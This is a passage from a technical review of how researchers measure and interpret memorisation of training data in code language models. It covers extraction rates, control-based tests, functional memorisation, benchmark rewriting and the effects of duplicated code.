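1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability p of extracting a sequence, a 95% chance of extracting it at least once requires n to be about 3/p attempts. At p = 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 per second.

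Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorisation. The text must score above a threshold set by matched controls, and a fixed procedure must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets the definition word for word, and 18.7% does if up to five tokens may differ.

The number of queries needed also depends on how the tester searches. Beam search keeps many promising continuations at once instead of sampling one at a time. The version tested took about as much computation as 20 samples and recovered some passages that sampling would probably not produce in 100,000 attempts.

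Likewise, with code, strong evidence that a model has memorised a few functions from a file would help to show that it trained on the file, but not that Copilot is likely to output those functions for an unrelated user.

### Estimating predictability without controls

The ratio that Tiwari and colleagues use in place of retraining also avoids the search for unseen text. It comes from Bayes' rule:

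P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

Here p is the prefix, s is the suffix, and P(s) is the suffix's average probability over all prefixes. A suffix can therefore be very probable after its own prefix either because it is common everywhere or because the two are closely linked. The researchers treat only the second case as memorisation, and require that

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The cutoff m removes text that the model is unlikely to produce, and n removes text that is merely common. Tiwari and colleagues estimated P(s) from 5,000 random prefixes and set m to 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token ones.

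Suppose the rest of a licence header has a probability of 0.9 after its own opening lines and an average probability of 0.005 after random prefixes, because a few of those prefixes also end partway through a licence. The ratio is 180. If the constants in the odd function have a probability of 0.5 after their own prefix and an average of 10⁻¹² after random prefixes, the ratio is 5 × 10¹¹.

Most sequences that would normally count as memorised in the largest OPT and Llama models failed this requirement. The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which Tiwari and colleagues take to mean that larger models reproduce more text by generalising from common or similar data.

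The number of sequences that pass depends on n, which has no natural value. The researchers set n to the average ratio for a few stock sentences, such as "Please let me know if you have any questions", each cut in half. But the second half of a stock sentence is also closely tied to the first. A suffix may therefore fail the requirement because it is less closely tied to its prefix than in a stock sentence, even if it is uncommon after random text. Unlike the conformal test's threshold, n does not guarantee any false-positive rate.

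The correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation also offers limited reassurance for code. It comes from 50 sequences ending in names that the researchers chose to range from very common to unique. Much of the correlation may reflect how often each name occurs, so it does not show that the ratio can recognise rare code that is easy to derive.

The method has so far been applied at scale only to base models, but most people who use a coding assistant are using a model further trained to follow instructions. That training changes which kinds of text a model assigns high probability to, so random web pages may no longer give a fair average.

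### Guessed and recalled passages

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of how it produced a match. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) studied training passages where Pythia models, prompted with 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. They recorded the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. They trained small image classifiers on these weights to see which ways of sorting the passages matched differences in the weights.

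The categories that Prashanth and colleagues had used for the same models matched poorly. Passages with few duplicates and no simple pattern, which those researchers called recollection, were especially hard to tell apart from the rest. A simpler division worked much better:

- A passage is a guess if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its second half closely resembles its first half.
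- Any other passage that the model completes exactly is recall.

The researchers scored each set of categories by its worst-classified category, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The new categories, together with passages that the model does not complete, scored 89.0%, and the old ones scored 64.7%.

Two of the guesses shown are code. One is a series of drawing commands in which only the numbers change. The other is a list of software components from the Kubernetes project, where each line repeats a long file path and changes a word or two. The list had only five duplicates, so it counted as recollection under the earlier categories. Code of this kind can make a model seem to have memorised a rare file when it has mostly continued a visible pattern.

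In *Guess or Recall?* (2025), an extended version of the paper, replacing the "guess" category with "code" lowered the score from 89.0% to 75.6%. This suggests that models do not complete all code in the same way, so a tester should not assume that a match is a guess just because it is code.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guesses, but give no overall percentage. They also suggest that recall of passages with only a few copies may be an illusion. Their evidence for this is weaker, because two groups can differ even if a classifier cannot separate them by their attention weights, and they did not examine the model's other layers, which may also store memorised text.

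Their definition of a guess also depends on the passage rather than on the model's training. If half of a passage repeats its prompt, the other half may still contain an arbitrary constant that the model had to recall. Unseen passages with the same amount of repetition would be a useful control. If the model completed these just as often, guessing alone could explain the matches.

### Would the test work on code?

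Cooper and colleagues tested encyclopaedia articles and books, so we can only infer how their test would apply to code. Comparing candidates from before a model's cutoff with controls from after it is the obvious approach, but new code differs from old code in several ways that shift the result in different directions.

| Problem with the controls | Effect on the threshold | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
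| They contain copies of older code that the model has memorised | Too high | Missing real recall |
| An AI model wrote them | Probably too high | Missing real recall |
| They use new libraries or new versions of old ones | Too low | Claiming recall of predictable code |
| The tester has removed common functions as suspected copies | Too low | Claiming recall of predictable code |

Older code copied into the controls is likely to be the largest problem. Even on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing these 12 raised the memorisation rate at the strictest false-positive level from 0.44% to 3.06%. New repositories often include whole libraries written years earlier. If just ten of the 999 control functions are memorised copies with near-certain suffixes, the tenth-highest score belongs to a copy, and hardly any candidate can beat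 it. The test would produce fewer false positives than its stated rate, but it would miss most of the recall.

Copies are harder to identify and remove in code than in prose. A passage of Poe in a new novel clearly comes from Poe, but a new function that matches an old one may be a copy, or another programmer may have written the same obvious code. If the tester removes every match, the remaining controls will be less predictable than ordinary code, and the threshold will be too low. Cooper and colleagues met the same problem with very short suffixes. Almost every one- or two-token continuation already exists somewhere in older text, so removing all matches would leave almost no controls.

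Code used as a control may also have been written by AI. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code on their own, chains of 20 successive requests based on the histories of real Python projects. Without outside help, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. Models can therefore write long stretches of a project, and a tester may be unable to tell which. Language models tend to give high probabilities to code like that written by similar models, so AI-written controls would probably raise the threshold. They could lower it instead if a newer model wrote them in a style that the tested model had rarely encountered.

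New libraries bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A model gives low probabilities to function names that a library added after the model's training cutoff, so older candidates can score higher than the controls for that reason alone. The same difference in dates inflates the results of membership inference tests.

These errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. A tester could roughly estimate their size by grouping the controls, for example into functions that use only long-established features and functions that use new ones. If the two groups give very different thresholds, the higher one is safer. Cooper and colleagues took a similar precaution by applying the strictest of their book thresholds to every book.

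A better source of controls would be code from before the cutoff that was never published, such as a company's old internal projects. It would use the same libraries as the candidates and contain little AI-generated code. It might still differ in style from public code, and it would include copies of open-source functions. But the tester could look for these copies without also having to account for differences in date.

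For some functions, no good controls exist. Almost any new prime test will be within a few edits of one in the training data, so it counts as a member if the membership rule tolerates small changes. Cooper and colleagues face a similar problem with the Sherlock Holmes stories, because there can be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. They suggest using a broader set of controls and stating the weaker claim that results. For the prime test, that claim would be only that the model predicts it more easily than most new functions, which would be true of any competent model. The odd function is a much better subject for the test, because programmers still write new functions full of arbitrary constants, and these can serve as controls.

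## What experiments on code models have found

Two studies from 2024 found that code models reproduce some of their training data word for word. Yang and colleagues gave CodeParrot, an open code model, an empty or random prompt, while Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen gave models the beginnings of common Python passages. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi note in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) that larger models memorised more in both studies. Common passages are likely to be both well memorised and easy to guess, so results for them are especially hard to interpret without unseen code for comparison.

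### Extraction before and after fine-tuning

Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They drew 1,000 passages of 300 tokens from the Java files in that data, gave the models up to 250 tokens of each, and counted a success only if greedy decoding produced the last 50 exactly. The largest model completed 54.9% of the passages. Every passage had more than three duplicates in the training data, so this rate is not typical of Java. They also didn't test the models on unseen Java, so some of the successes may have come from prediction rather than recall.

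Their work on fine-tuning has a partial baseline, because they tested the models both before and after it. They fine-tuned the models for three epochs on 20,000 Java files from projects whose licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's original training data. In both tests, they prompted the models with 100 tokens from these files. The table shows the share of passages that the 15-billion-parameter model completed exactly.

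| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

The most repeated passages had the highest extraction rate after fine-tuning, but the model could complete 30% of them before it. Many were probably licences. Salerno and colleagues sorted by hand 917 passages that occurred three times. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model completed 120 of these, including 107 licences, and it had presumably learned the licence texts from other files.

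Leaving out the licences makes the effect of fine-tuning much clearer. The smallest model completed 13 of the other 633 passages (2%) before fine-tuning and 215 (34%) afterwards. About half of the 215 were documentation and about a quarter were program logic. Since the model could complete so few passages beforehand, it probably recalled most of the 215 from the fine-tuning data. Some of the rise may instead come from learning the general style of these files. A test on similar files left out of fine-tuning would have measured this effect.

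Fine-tuning also made the original training data harder to extract. The largest model's extraction rate fell from 54.9% to 23.5%, but it may still have memorised the passages that could no longer be extracted. With 100-token prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning, then rose to 11.0% after the second. The fine-tuning data did not contain the tested passages, so the model had probably kept at least some of them throughout.

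### Licences and loops

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, from December 2025, uses a similar comparison. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on Python files from 25 popular GitHub repositories that were newer than any of the models. They took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from these files, prompted each model with the first half of each passage, and sampled five continuations. A passage counted as memorised if any of the five matched the second half exactly or scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that compares syntax and data flow as well as wording. They discarded passages the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

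Memorisation rates were low overall. Licences were by far the most memorised type, but they made up only 0.7% of the 3,000 passages, or about 21, so this result depends on very few texts. The study's figure of 25.2% for control-flow statements may describe the sample rather than what the models memorised, because it is identical to their share of the code passages tested.

Discarding passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning removes much of the predictable text, but five samples are too few to catch all of it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a passage in each sample, both before and after fine-tuning. There is a 33% chance that all five samples fail before fine-tuning and a 67% chance that at least one succeeds afterwards. The passage would therefore count as memorised 22% of the time, although fine-tuning made no difference.

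The researchers also fine-tuned the models with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits how much any one example can change the model. They were testing it as a safeguard, but the results also roughly indicate which matches depend on particular passages. Even with the mildest setting, memorisation fell by about 100% for import statements and 70% for licences, but by only about 20% for control flow. Many of the control-flow matches therefore probably came from general knowledge of code or from patterns shared by many files. This evidence is only rough because the noise also makes it harder for the model to learn from the whole dataset.

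### Testing what the code does

All these tests compare text, so they would miss a model that had learned a company's pricing rules and wrote them in a different style. Meeus and colleagues looked for such cases in June 2026. They use the term functional memorisation for code that behaves like a training function but has different text.

Instead of training a reference model from scratch, they used a checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. For OLMo 3, a family of open models, the reference was the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. The target was the same model after midtraining, a later stage on a smaller selection of data. The functions to be tested came from the midtraining data. The procedure has four steps:

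1. Take functions of 10 to 50 lines from the midtraining data, and have a language model select those with meaningful logic, such as business rules that an owner would want to keep private. About 7% to 10% pass this filter.
2. Give both models the function's signature (its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what it does. Let each model write the function by greedy decoding.
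3. Have a coding agent design ten test cases from the original function, then run the original and both generated versions on each one. The agent records return values, errors, printed text, and changes to files or objects.
4. Calculate each version's functional similarity, the share of valid test cases in which it behaves exactly like the original.

A function counts as functionally memorised if the target's version has a functional similarity of at least 0.8, the reference's version has less than 0.8, and the target's text is not a near copy. A near copy scores at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

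Most real functions do not run on their own because they rely on other parts of a project, a database or a web service. The agents built substitutes for these and got a conclusive result for about 90% of functions in most datasets. When the same language model wrote the test cases and supporting code without working as an agent, it got a conclusive result for only 12.8% of the Python functions, even with one chance to correct errors.

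One training function calculates a sales commission from a city and a sales volume. Given only the signature, the target model wrote a function with rates for the same three Bulgarian cities (Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv) and the same sales thresholds. The generated function organised the calculation differently, so its BLEU score was only 0.26, but it behaved like the original in 80% of test cases. The reference model wrote a function with flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. The target model could not have produced the Bulgarian cities or the thresholds through programming skill alone, so this is very strong evidence of recall.

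### How often it happened

The models had functionally memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the filtered functions, depending on the model and dataset. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had the highest rates, from 1.0% to 3.4%, compared with 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's rate was 3.4% in C and Rust and 1.7% in Java and Go. Two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, had rates of 0.3% to 0.5%.

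Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text matching flagged did not behave like the original. In one of these, the target model reproduced a request to Goodreads almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced a secret access key with a variable name. The generated function had a functional similarity of zero, although its text is good evidence of recall. An audit that used only one of the two tests would miss many cases.

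The 92.2% figure partly reflects the strict threshold for near copies. For Python functions from CraneCode, a collection of filtered and rewritten code, a lower BLEU threshold would have found 29% of the functionally equivalent functions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Asking a language model whether two functions do the same thing found 68% at the same false-positive rate, and takes less computation than running the code. But only about 2% of the CraneCode functions were equivalent, so in a sample of 1,000 the language model would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 10.

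### What the reference model's matches mean

After midtraining, the larger OLMo 3 model (the target) reproduced 1.6% of 5,000 CraneCode functions, or about 80, almost word for word. The reference model reproduced 1.2%, or about 60, before midtraining. Meeus and colleagues classify 0.5%, or about 25, as counterfactually memorised because only the target reproduced them. The reference must therefore have reproduced the target's other 55 or so functions, plus about five that the target did not.

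A plain extraction test would have counted all 80 as memorised, but the comparison shows that about two thirds of them did not depend on midtraining. In those cases the model may have generalised or recalled code from pretraining, because the reference model may have trained on the code from which CraneCode was rewritten, or on other copies of it. The 1.2% therefore combines the two in unknown proportions.

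Midtraining probably had some effect, even though the gap is small. It gained about 25 functions and lost five, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. But each model had only one attempt at each function, from a short prompt, so the gap doesn't show how much either model could reproduce with other prompts or more attempts.

The number of lost functions is larger for functional similarity. In C, the target's version behaved like the original for 8.1% of functions and the reference's for 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Yet Meeus and colleagues count 3.4% as functionally memorised. This is possible only if the reference reproduced at least another 1.6% that the target did not. Midtraining may have erased some of these from memory, but small changes to a model can also change whether a greedy continuation behaves like the original. If such random changes produce as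 many gains as losses, they could explain up to about half of the 3.4%.

Some of the matches are clearly more robust than this. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get the target model to write something different for 275 Python functions whose text or behaviour it had memorised. They sampled repeatedly with increased randomness, but for 80 functions they never got a valid version that differed enough from the original in both wording and behaviour. They attribute this to the model reproducing these functions almost every time.

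### How the design affects the rates

An ideal reference model would have trained on everything except the function being tested. The checkpoints differ from this ideal in ways that bias the results in opposite directions.

Some of the functions had also appeared in pretraining. Stack-Edu, the source of all the C, Java, Rust and Go functions and some of the Python ones, was part of both stages of OLMo 3's training. The comparison cannot count a function as memorised if the reference model already recalls it, so the reported rates are too low. StarCoder is the most extreme case, because its reference model had already trained on the same Python data and the target trained on it for about two more epochs. The low rates for StarCoder therefore measure the memorisation added by the extra training, not the model's total memorisation.

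General skill biases the rates upwards, because midtraining included much more than the tested functions and may have made the target better at programming overall. One of the published examples is a Go function that limits how often a user can make a request. It uses a standard technique called a leaky bucket, in which capacity refills over time and each request uses up some of it. The target got this right and the reference got it wrong, but a model that was better at programming could have written the function without having trained on it. That explanation doesn't work for the Bulgarian commission rates.

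Midtraining may also have taught the target the style of the data. In the published CraneCode examples of functional memorisation, the target begins with a structured description of the function, as the training code does, whereas the reference begins with the code itself. Matching this style raises the text similarity even if the model has memorised nothing about that function.

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that better generalisation may explain some of their cases. They limited this by leaving out descriptions and choosing functions with meaningful logic. They could have measured it by keeping similar functions out of midtraining and also testing both models on those. Any advantage the target model had on these functions would show how much general skill and style contributed.

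The filter's effect on the rates is harder to predict. Unusual logic is difficult for the reference model to generate, so a match by the target model is stronger evidence of recall, but such logic is also harder for the target model to reproduce. The rates therefore can't be applied to code in general.

The filter also let through functions that it should probably have excluded. Its instructions rule out known algorithms, coursework and programming puzzles, but several published examples look like these. One Rust function adds a number to a key, computes a hash (a scrambled code) of the result, and checks whether the hash starts with five zeros, much like a puzzle from the Advent of Code series. A Java function checks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. Recalling a popular exercise is still recall, but it doesn't leak the private business logic that the filter was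 designed to find.

Finally, the reference model lacks all of the midtraining data, not just one function. The functionally memorised functions tended to have many other functions in that data with similar logic but different wording. A positive result therefore shows at most that the model learned the logic from the midtraining data, not that it needed one particular file.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

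Researchers can also look for signs of recall without a reference model or access to training data by changing a familiar task so that its usual solution no longer works. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, call this code rewriting. They start from the solution to a benchmark problem, change one piece of its logic, and generate a new problem description to match. A model that understands the new description should change its answer, while one that relies on the remembered solution will tend to repeat it.

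An example from an earlier version of the study starts with a function that calculates the area of a rectangle from its two sides. The rewritten task gives the perimeter and one side instead. For a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, the other side is 4 and the area is 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but did not halve the result, which would give an area of 24. This looks more like an ordinary mistake than a reuse of the original formula. Two fine-tuned versions of the model did apply that formula to the new inputs, multiplying the perimeter by the side, which would give 42.

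To separate these kinds of failure, Zhang, Chen and colleagues combine the drop in accuracy with the similarity between the model's new answers and the original solutions. Their Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) is

HMI = similarity × max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a relative drop of 0.25, and the average similarity is 0.6, the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The index stays low if the model reuses the old structure but adapts it correctly, or if it fails in a way that doesn't resemble the old solution.

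On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest general Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to zero for the largest (32 billion). The larger models' answers often remained similar to the original solutions but were more often correct. Measuring similarity alone would have missed this improvement. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of problems, even the largest models often failed to adapt.

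Four programmers judged the rewritten task to be similar in difficulty to the original in 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs. The rest were split about evenly between harder and easier rewrites.

A fine-tuning experiment in the earlier version shows how the test behaves on known training data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved 40.7% of a set of MBPP+ problems and 42.0% of their rewritten versions. After 40 epochs of fine-tuning on the original problems, it solved 62.4% of the originals but only 26.5% of the rewritten ones. Its answers to the rewritten problems also became more like the original solutions, with average similarity rising from 0.13 to 0.64, so it was often reusing what it had learned from the originals. But its accuracy on separate, unseen problems fell too, from 35.1% to 7.0%, so some of its failures on the rewritten problems may reflect a general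 loss of ability.

Code rewriting can thus show that a model fails to adapt a familiar solution, but the researchers say it cannot show whether the original problem was in the training data. A model that never trained on the problem might fail because it misread a small change, and a capable model could have memorised the original solution perfectly and still solve the new task. The test is therefore more useful for judging how a model will cope with new problems than for deciding where a piece of code came from.

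### Small changes to familiar code

Other tests make small changes to the input that leave the correct answer the same, and check whether performance drops. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) make increasingly strong changes that a human would ignore, and record the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. They assume that performance falls suddenly when it relies on memorised answers and gradually when it relies on general understanding.

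Across eight open code models and 19 benchmarks, StarCoder had one of the highest scores, up to 0.8, on APPS, a set of programming problems. Its training data included APPS, so this result fits the assumption. But the researchers acknowledge that a high score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to handle the changed problem. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs that many researchers suspect is in training data, had fairly low scores of 0.2 to 0.4. This does not show that the benchmark was absent from the models' training data, because they may have trained on these bugs and still generalised well from them.

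*RepoReasoner* (2026) tests whether models can predict the output of code from whole repositories, using both original code and rewritten versions with the same logic. On the first attempt, all seven models scored 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower on the rewritten code. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. *RepoReasoner* presents this as confirmation that memorisation contributes to the models' success, but automatic rewriting may also make code less natural and so harder to follow. Applying the same changes to code written after the models' training cutoffs would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell by as much on the newer code, memorisation would not be needed to explain the drop.

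## Duplicates: when removing one copy changes nothing

Several of these experiments compare a model trained on a piece of code with a model trained without it. With public code, the second model has often trained on another copy. It may then reproduce the code just as well, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that neither model is recalling it.

### How much public code is copied

In *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, Lopes describes a search for copied files in about 4.5 million GitHub projects as of 2017, excluding official forks. She and seven co-authors published the study that year. The projects contained about 430 million files in Java, C, C++, Python and JavaScript, including 262 million in JavaScript, but only about 85 million files were distinct. Just 6% of the JavaScript files were distinct, largely because many developers upload the libraries they use along with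 their own code.

Near copies are harder to count than exact ones. Lopes calculated that comparing every JavaScript file with every other would take almost 22 million years at 10 milliseconds per comparison. Her team reduced each file to its token counts, which makes files quicker to compare but ignores token order.

Developers of language models usually remove many duplicates before training, but plenty remain. The makers of SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset, removed near-identical documents from a larger dataset, roughly halving its size. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) still found more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama. These repeats remain because documents that differ overall can share long passages.

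### What repetition does to extraction

Repetition makes extraction much more likely. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. A year later, Nikhil Kandpal and two co-authors reported that models generate a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it occurs ten times in the training data rather than once. Salerno and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed the same pattern for code.

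Some of this effect may arise because text that many people repeat also tends to be easy to guess. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting new passages into training data at frequencies they chose. They trained each saved copy of a Pythia model further in two separate runs, one on the original data and one with the passages inserted.

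Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a single exposure by inserting each passage into one batch and training for another 200 steps. With batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens of a passage on average, even when recall was highest. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which each sequence has less effect. They therefore consider it extremely unlikely that models of up to about this size memorise an arbitrary passage after training on it once.

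About 6% of the passages that the model had memorised were apparent exceptions, which seemed to occur less than once in five million training examples. Of these, 54% were templates, usually with the variable parts already in the prompt, and 21% were variants of text that occurred elsewhere with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The others followed simple patterns or combined common phrases. Some were not memorised at all, because an earlier version of the model could complete them before it had trained on them.

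These results don't necessarily conflict with the high scores that Zhang and colleagues found for single news articles, because they trained their models for 60 epochs, and so on each article 60 times. A file that appears once in the training data of a code model trained for one epoch will usually leave a much weaker trace.

### Why the score for one copy disappears

A simple calculation shows what copies do to counterfactual memorisation. Suppose that a model trained on j identical copies of a function reproduces it with probability

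p(j) = 1 − 0.5ʲ

One copy gives a probability of 0.5, two give 0.75, and ten give 0.999. This curve is only an illustration, and real models will follow a different one. Suppose also that the corpus contains k copies, and that a tester trains many models on random subsets, where each copy has a 50% chance of being in each subset.

To score one copy, the tester compares its IN and OUT models. Let B be the number of the other k − 1 copies in a subset. An IN model has trained on B + 1 copies and an OUT model on B, so the difference in probability is

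p(B + 1) − p(B) = 0.5 × 0.5ᴮ

Each of the other copies multiplies this difference by 0.5 if it is in the subset and by 1 if it is not. On average, it multiplies the difference by 0.75. The score for one copy is therefore

0.5 × 0.75ᵏ⁻¹

| Copies in the corpus | OUT models that reproduce the function | IN models that reproduce it | Score for one copy | Chance that a model trained on all copies reproduces it |
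|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 62.5% | 0.375 | 75% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0.0000000000002 | Almost 100% |

A model trained on all 100 copies is almost certain to reproduce the function, yet each copy scores practically zero. A tester who scored every file in turn would conclude that the model had memorised none of them. Even with ten copies, the effect would be hard to detect, because with 200 IN and 200 OUT models the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.02.

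The score also depends on how large the subsets are, even when the function and the kind of model stay the same. If each copy has a one in four chance of entering a subset, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the score for one of ten copies is 0.15. If the tester instead removes only one of the ten copies from the full corpus, the difference is 0.001.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a more realistic curve would stay near zero for the first few copies. In the extreme case, a model reproduces the function only if it has trained on at least five copies, so one copy makes a difference only if the subset contains exactly four of the others. With subsets half the size of the corpus, that copy's score is zero if the corpus has fewer than five copies, 0.27 if it has nine, and 0.007 if it has 20. A single file can therefore score low because its code is too rare to be memorised or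 because it is so common that one copy makes no difference.

### Removing every copy

The obvious repair is to include or remove all the copies together. If G is the group of copies, the score becomes

mem(G) = Pr[reproduces the function | trained on all of G] − Pr[reproduces it | trained on none of G]

On the illustrative curve, this is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, or 0.999 for ten copies. It also fits the meaning of recall better, because recall depends on the model having trained on the code or a copy of it.

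A tester can't calculate this score from models trained on ordinary random subsets. With ten copies and half-sized subsets, only one subset in 1,024 would contain no copy, so 400 models would probably not include a suitable OUT model. The tester has to find the groups before training, then include or leave out each whole group at random when building a subset.

To find the groups, the tester must decide what counts as a copy, and mistakes distort the score. If the tester finds nine of the ten copies but misses the tenth, the OUT models will still reproduce the function half the time, and the score falls from 0.999 to 0.499. If the tester misses three, it falls to 0.124. Defining a copy too broadly causes the opposite error. If the tester removes every file that contains a prime test along with the textbook's version, the resulting models may be unable to write one, but this would not show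 that other models had recalled the textbook.

The same decision arises in court. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who wins access to a developer's ten trillion tokens of training data and must decide what to search for. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Faster methods for finding near copies still depend on shared runs of words, and comparing texts by meaning would take too much computation at that scale.

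### Deleting passages by their overlap

The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the rule for removing copies. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then tested it on the first 50 tokens of every document. The model completed 151,598 of these passages word for word from their first 25 tokens. The researchers deleted those passages from the training data under four rules and trained a new model from scratch for each.

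| What they deleted | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 40.1% |
| Any 50-token stretch that shared 20 consecutive tokens with a passage | 8.0% |
| Any that shared ten | 2.6% |
| Any that shared five | 1.1% |

The result for exact deletion was almost the same for models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Of the longer, 100-token passages that the original model could complete, the new model still completed 43% after exact deletion and 0.8% under the ten-token rule.

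Some of the surviving passages show why exact deletion is weak. One was a version of the line "We hold these truths to be self-evident" from the US Declaration of Independence, with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting this version leaves the original, which appears on many other pages. Another was an advertisement for custom essays. The data contained many versions of it that differed only in the essay's title. Code has similar near-duplicates, such as a library file with a changed comment, or generated functions that differ only in the name of a field.

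Liu and colleagues also repeated the training with exact deletion, for five runs in total. Each new model completed between 40% and 44% of the deleted passages, but only 22.5% of the passages were completed in all five runs. A single retrained model can therefore give a good estimate of how many deleted passages can still be completed, but it is unreliable for any one passage. A developer who retrained once without their function and found that the model no longer wrote it might get a different result from a second run.

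### Training sets that defeat the rule

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make a model complete a text that shared no long run of tokens with the model's training data. They mainly used three texts of about 250 tokens, including excerpts from a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. The texts were too recent for one of the two model families to have trained on them, and almost certainly too recent for the other.

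For each text they made 2,000 altered versions and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. They used three kinds of alteration, alone or in combination:

- They cut the text into overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens.
- They replaced tokens at regular intervals or at random positions with random ones.
- They switched letters between upper and lower case at random, which changes how the tokenizer splits the words.

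A completion counted as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the original. Cutting the text into pieces of 25 tokens mostly failed. Replacing tokens worked very well, and even the smallest model completed its target word for word after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. Changing letter case also generally worked, and larger models tended to succeed more often. In one of the combined settings, a few dozen training steps were enough.

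Each altered version is missing a different part of the text, so together they contain all of it. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train a model on the answers to a coding benchmark and still report no overlap between the training data and the benchmark.

### Does this undermine extraction as evidence?

Cooper and colleagues dispute that these results show a word-for-word completion to be poor evidence of memorisation. They argue that Liu and colleagues left near copies of the deleted passages in the training data, then treated the passages as non-members. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition of membership, which tolerates a few edits, the passage from the Declaration of Independence would still be a member after the deletion, so completing it would be memorisation.

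This is a convincing explanation for most of what survived exact deletion. Liu and colleagues largely agree, since they describe many of these passages as members in practice. An earlier draft, which Liu shows in the slides, called completion "strong evidence" of membership. But the direct evidence for near copies is thin. Because the search took a lot of computation, the researchers looked for near copies of only six passages, two for each of the three weaker rules. They found near copies of all six, but they counted any text that differed by fewer than 20 tokens out of 50. Under a stricter limit, such as five tokens, some of the passages might count as non-members.

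Near copies explain fewer of the passages that survived the five-token rule. Most of those passages were alphabets, times tables, repeated headings and similar patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them. One was a list of the first US presidents with their terms of office, which the model may have put together from facts it had learned in other wording. A code model could do the same with a table of web error codes. Cooper and colleagues' conformal test would guard against mistaking such text for memorisation, but only if the controls include enough similar text.

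The objection does not apply to the training sets built to defeat the rule. A version with half its tokens replaced is well outside any reasonable edit distance of the target, so the target is a non-member under Cooper and colleagues' definition too, although the model clearly learned it from the altered versions. But ordinary training data rarely contain 2,000 altered versions of one text, and Liu and colleagues say they could not produce the same effect with natural data.

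Liu and colleagues therefore show that searching for shared runs of tokens cannot settle whether a model learned a text from its training data. They found no example of a model writing a long, unpredictable text without having learned it, and their results do not establish that this happens. A model that completes the thirty-line function with the odd constants has almost certainly trained on that function or a close variant, but the completion does not reveal whose version it was.

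### How much a near copy counts

Shilov and colleagues measured how much near copies contribute to memorisation. They extended their earlier experiment with planted sequences to four models with roughly one to three billion parameters, and worked out how many exact copies a near copy is worth:

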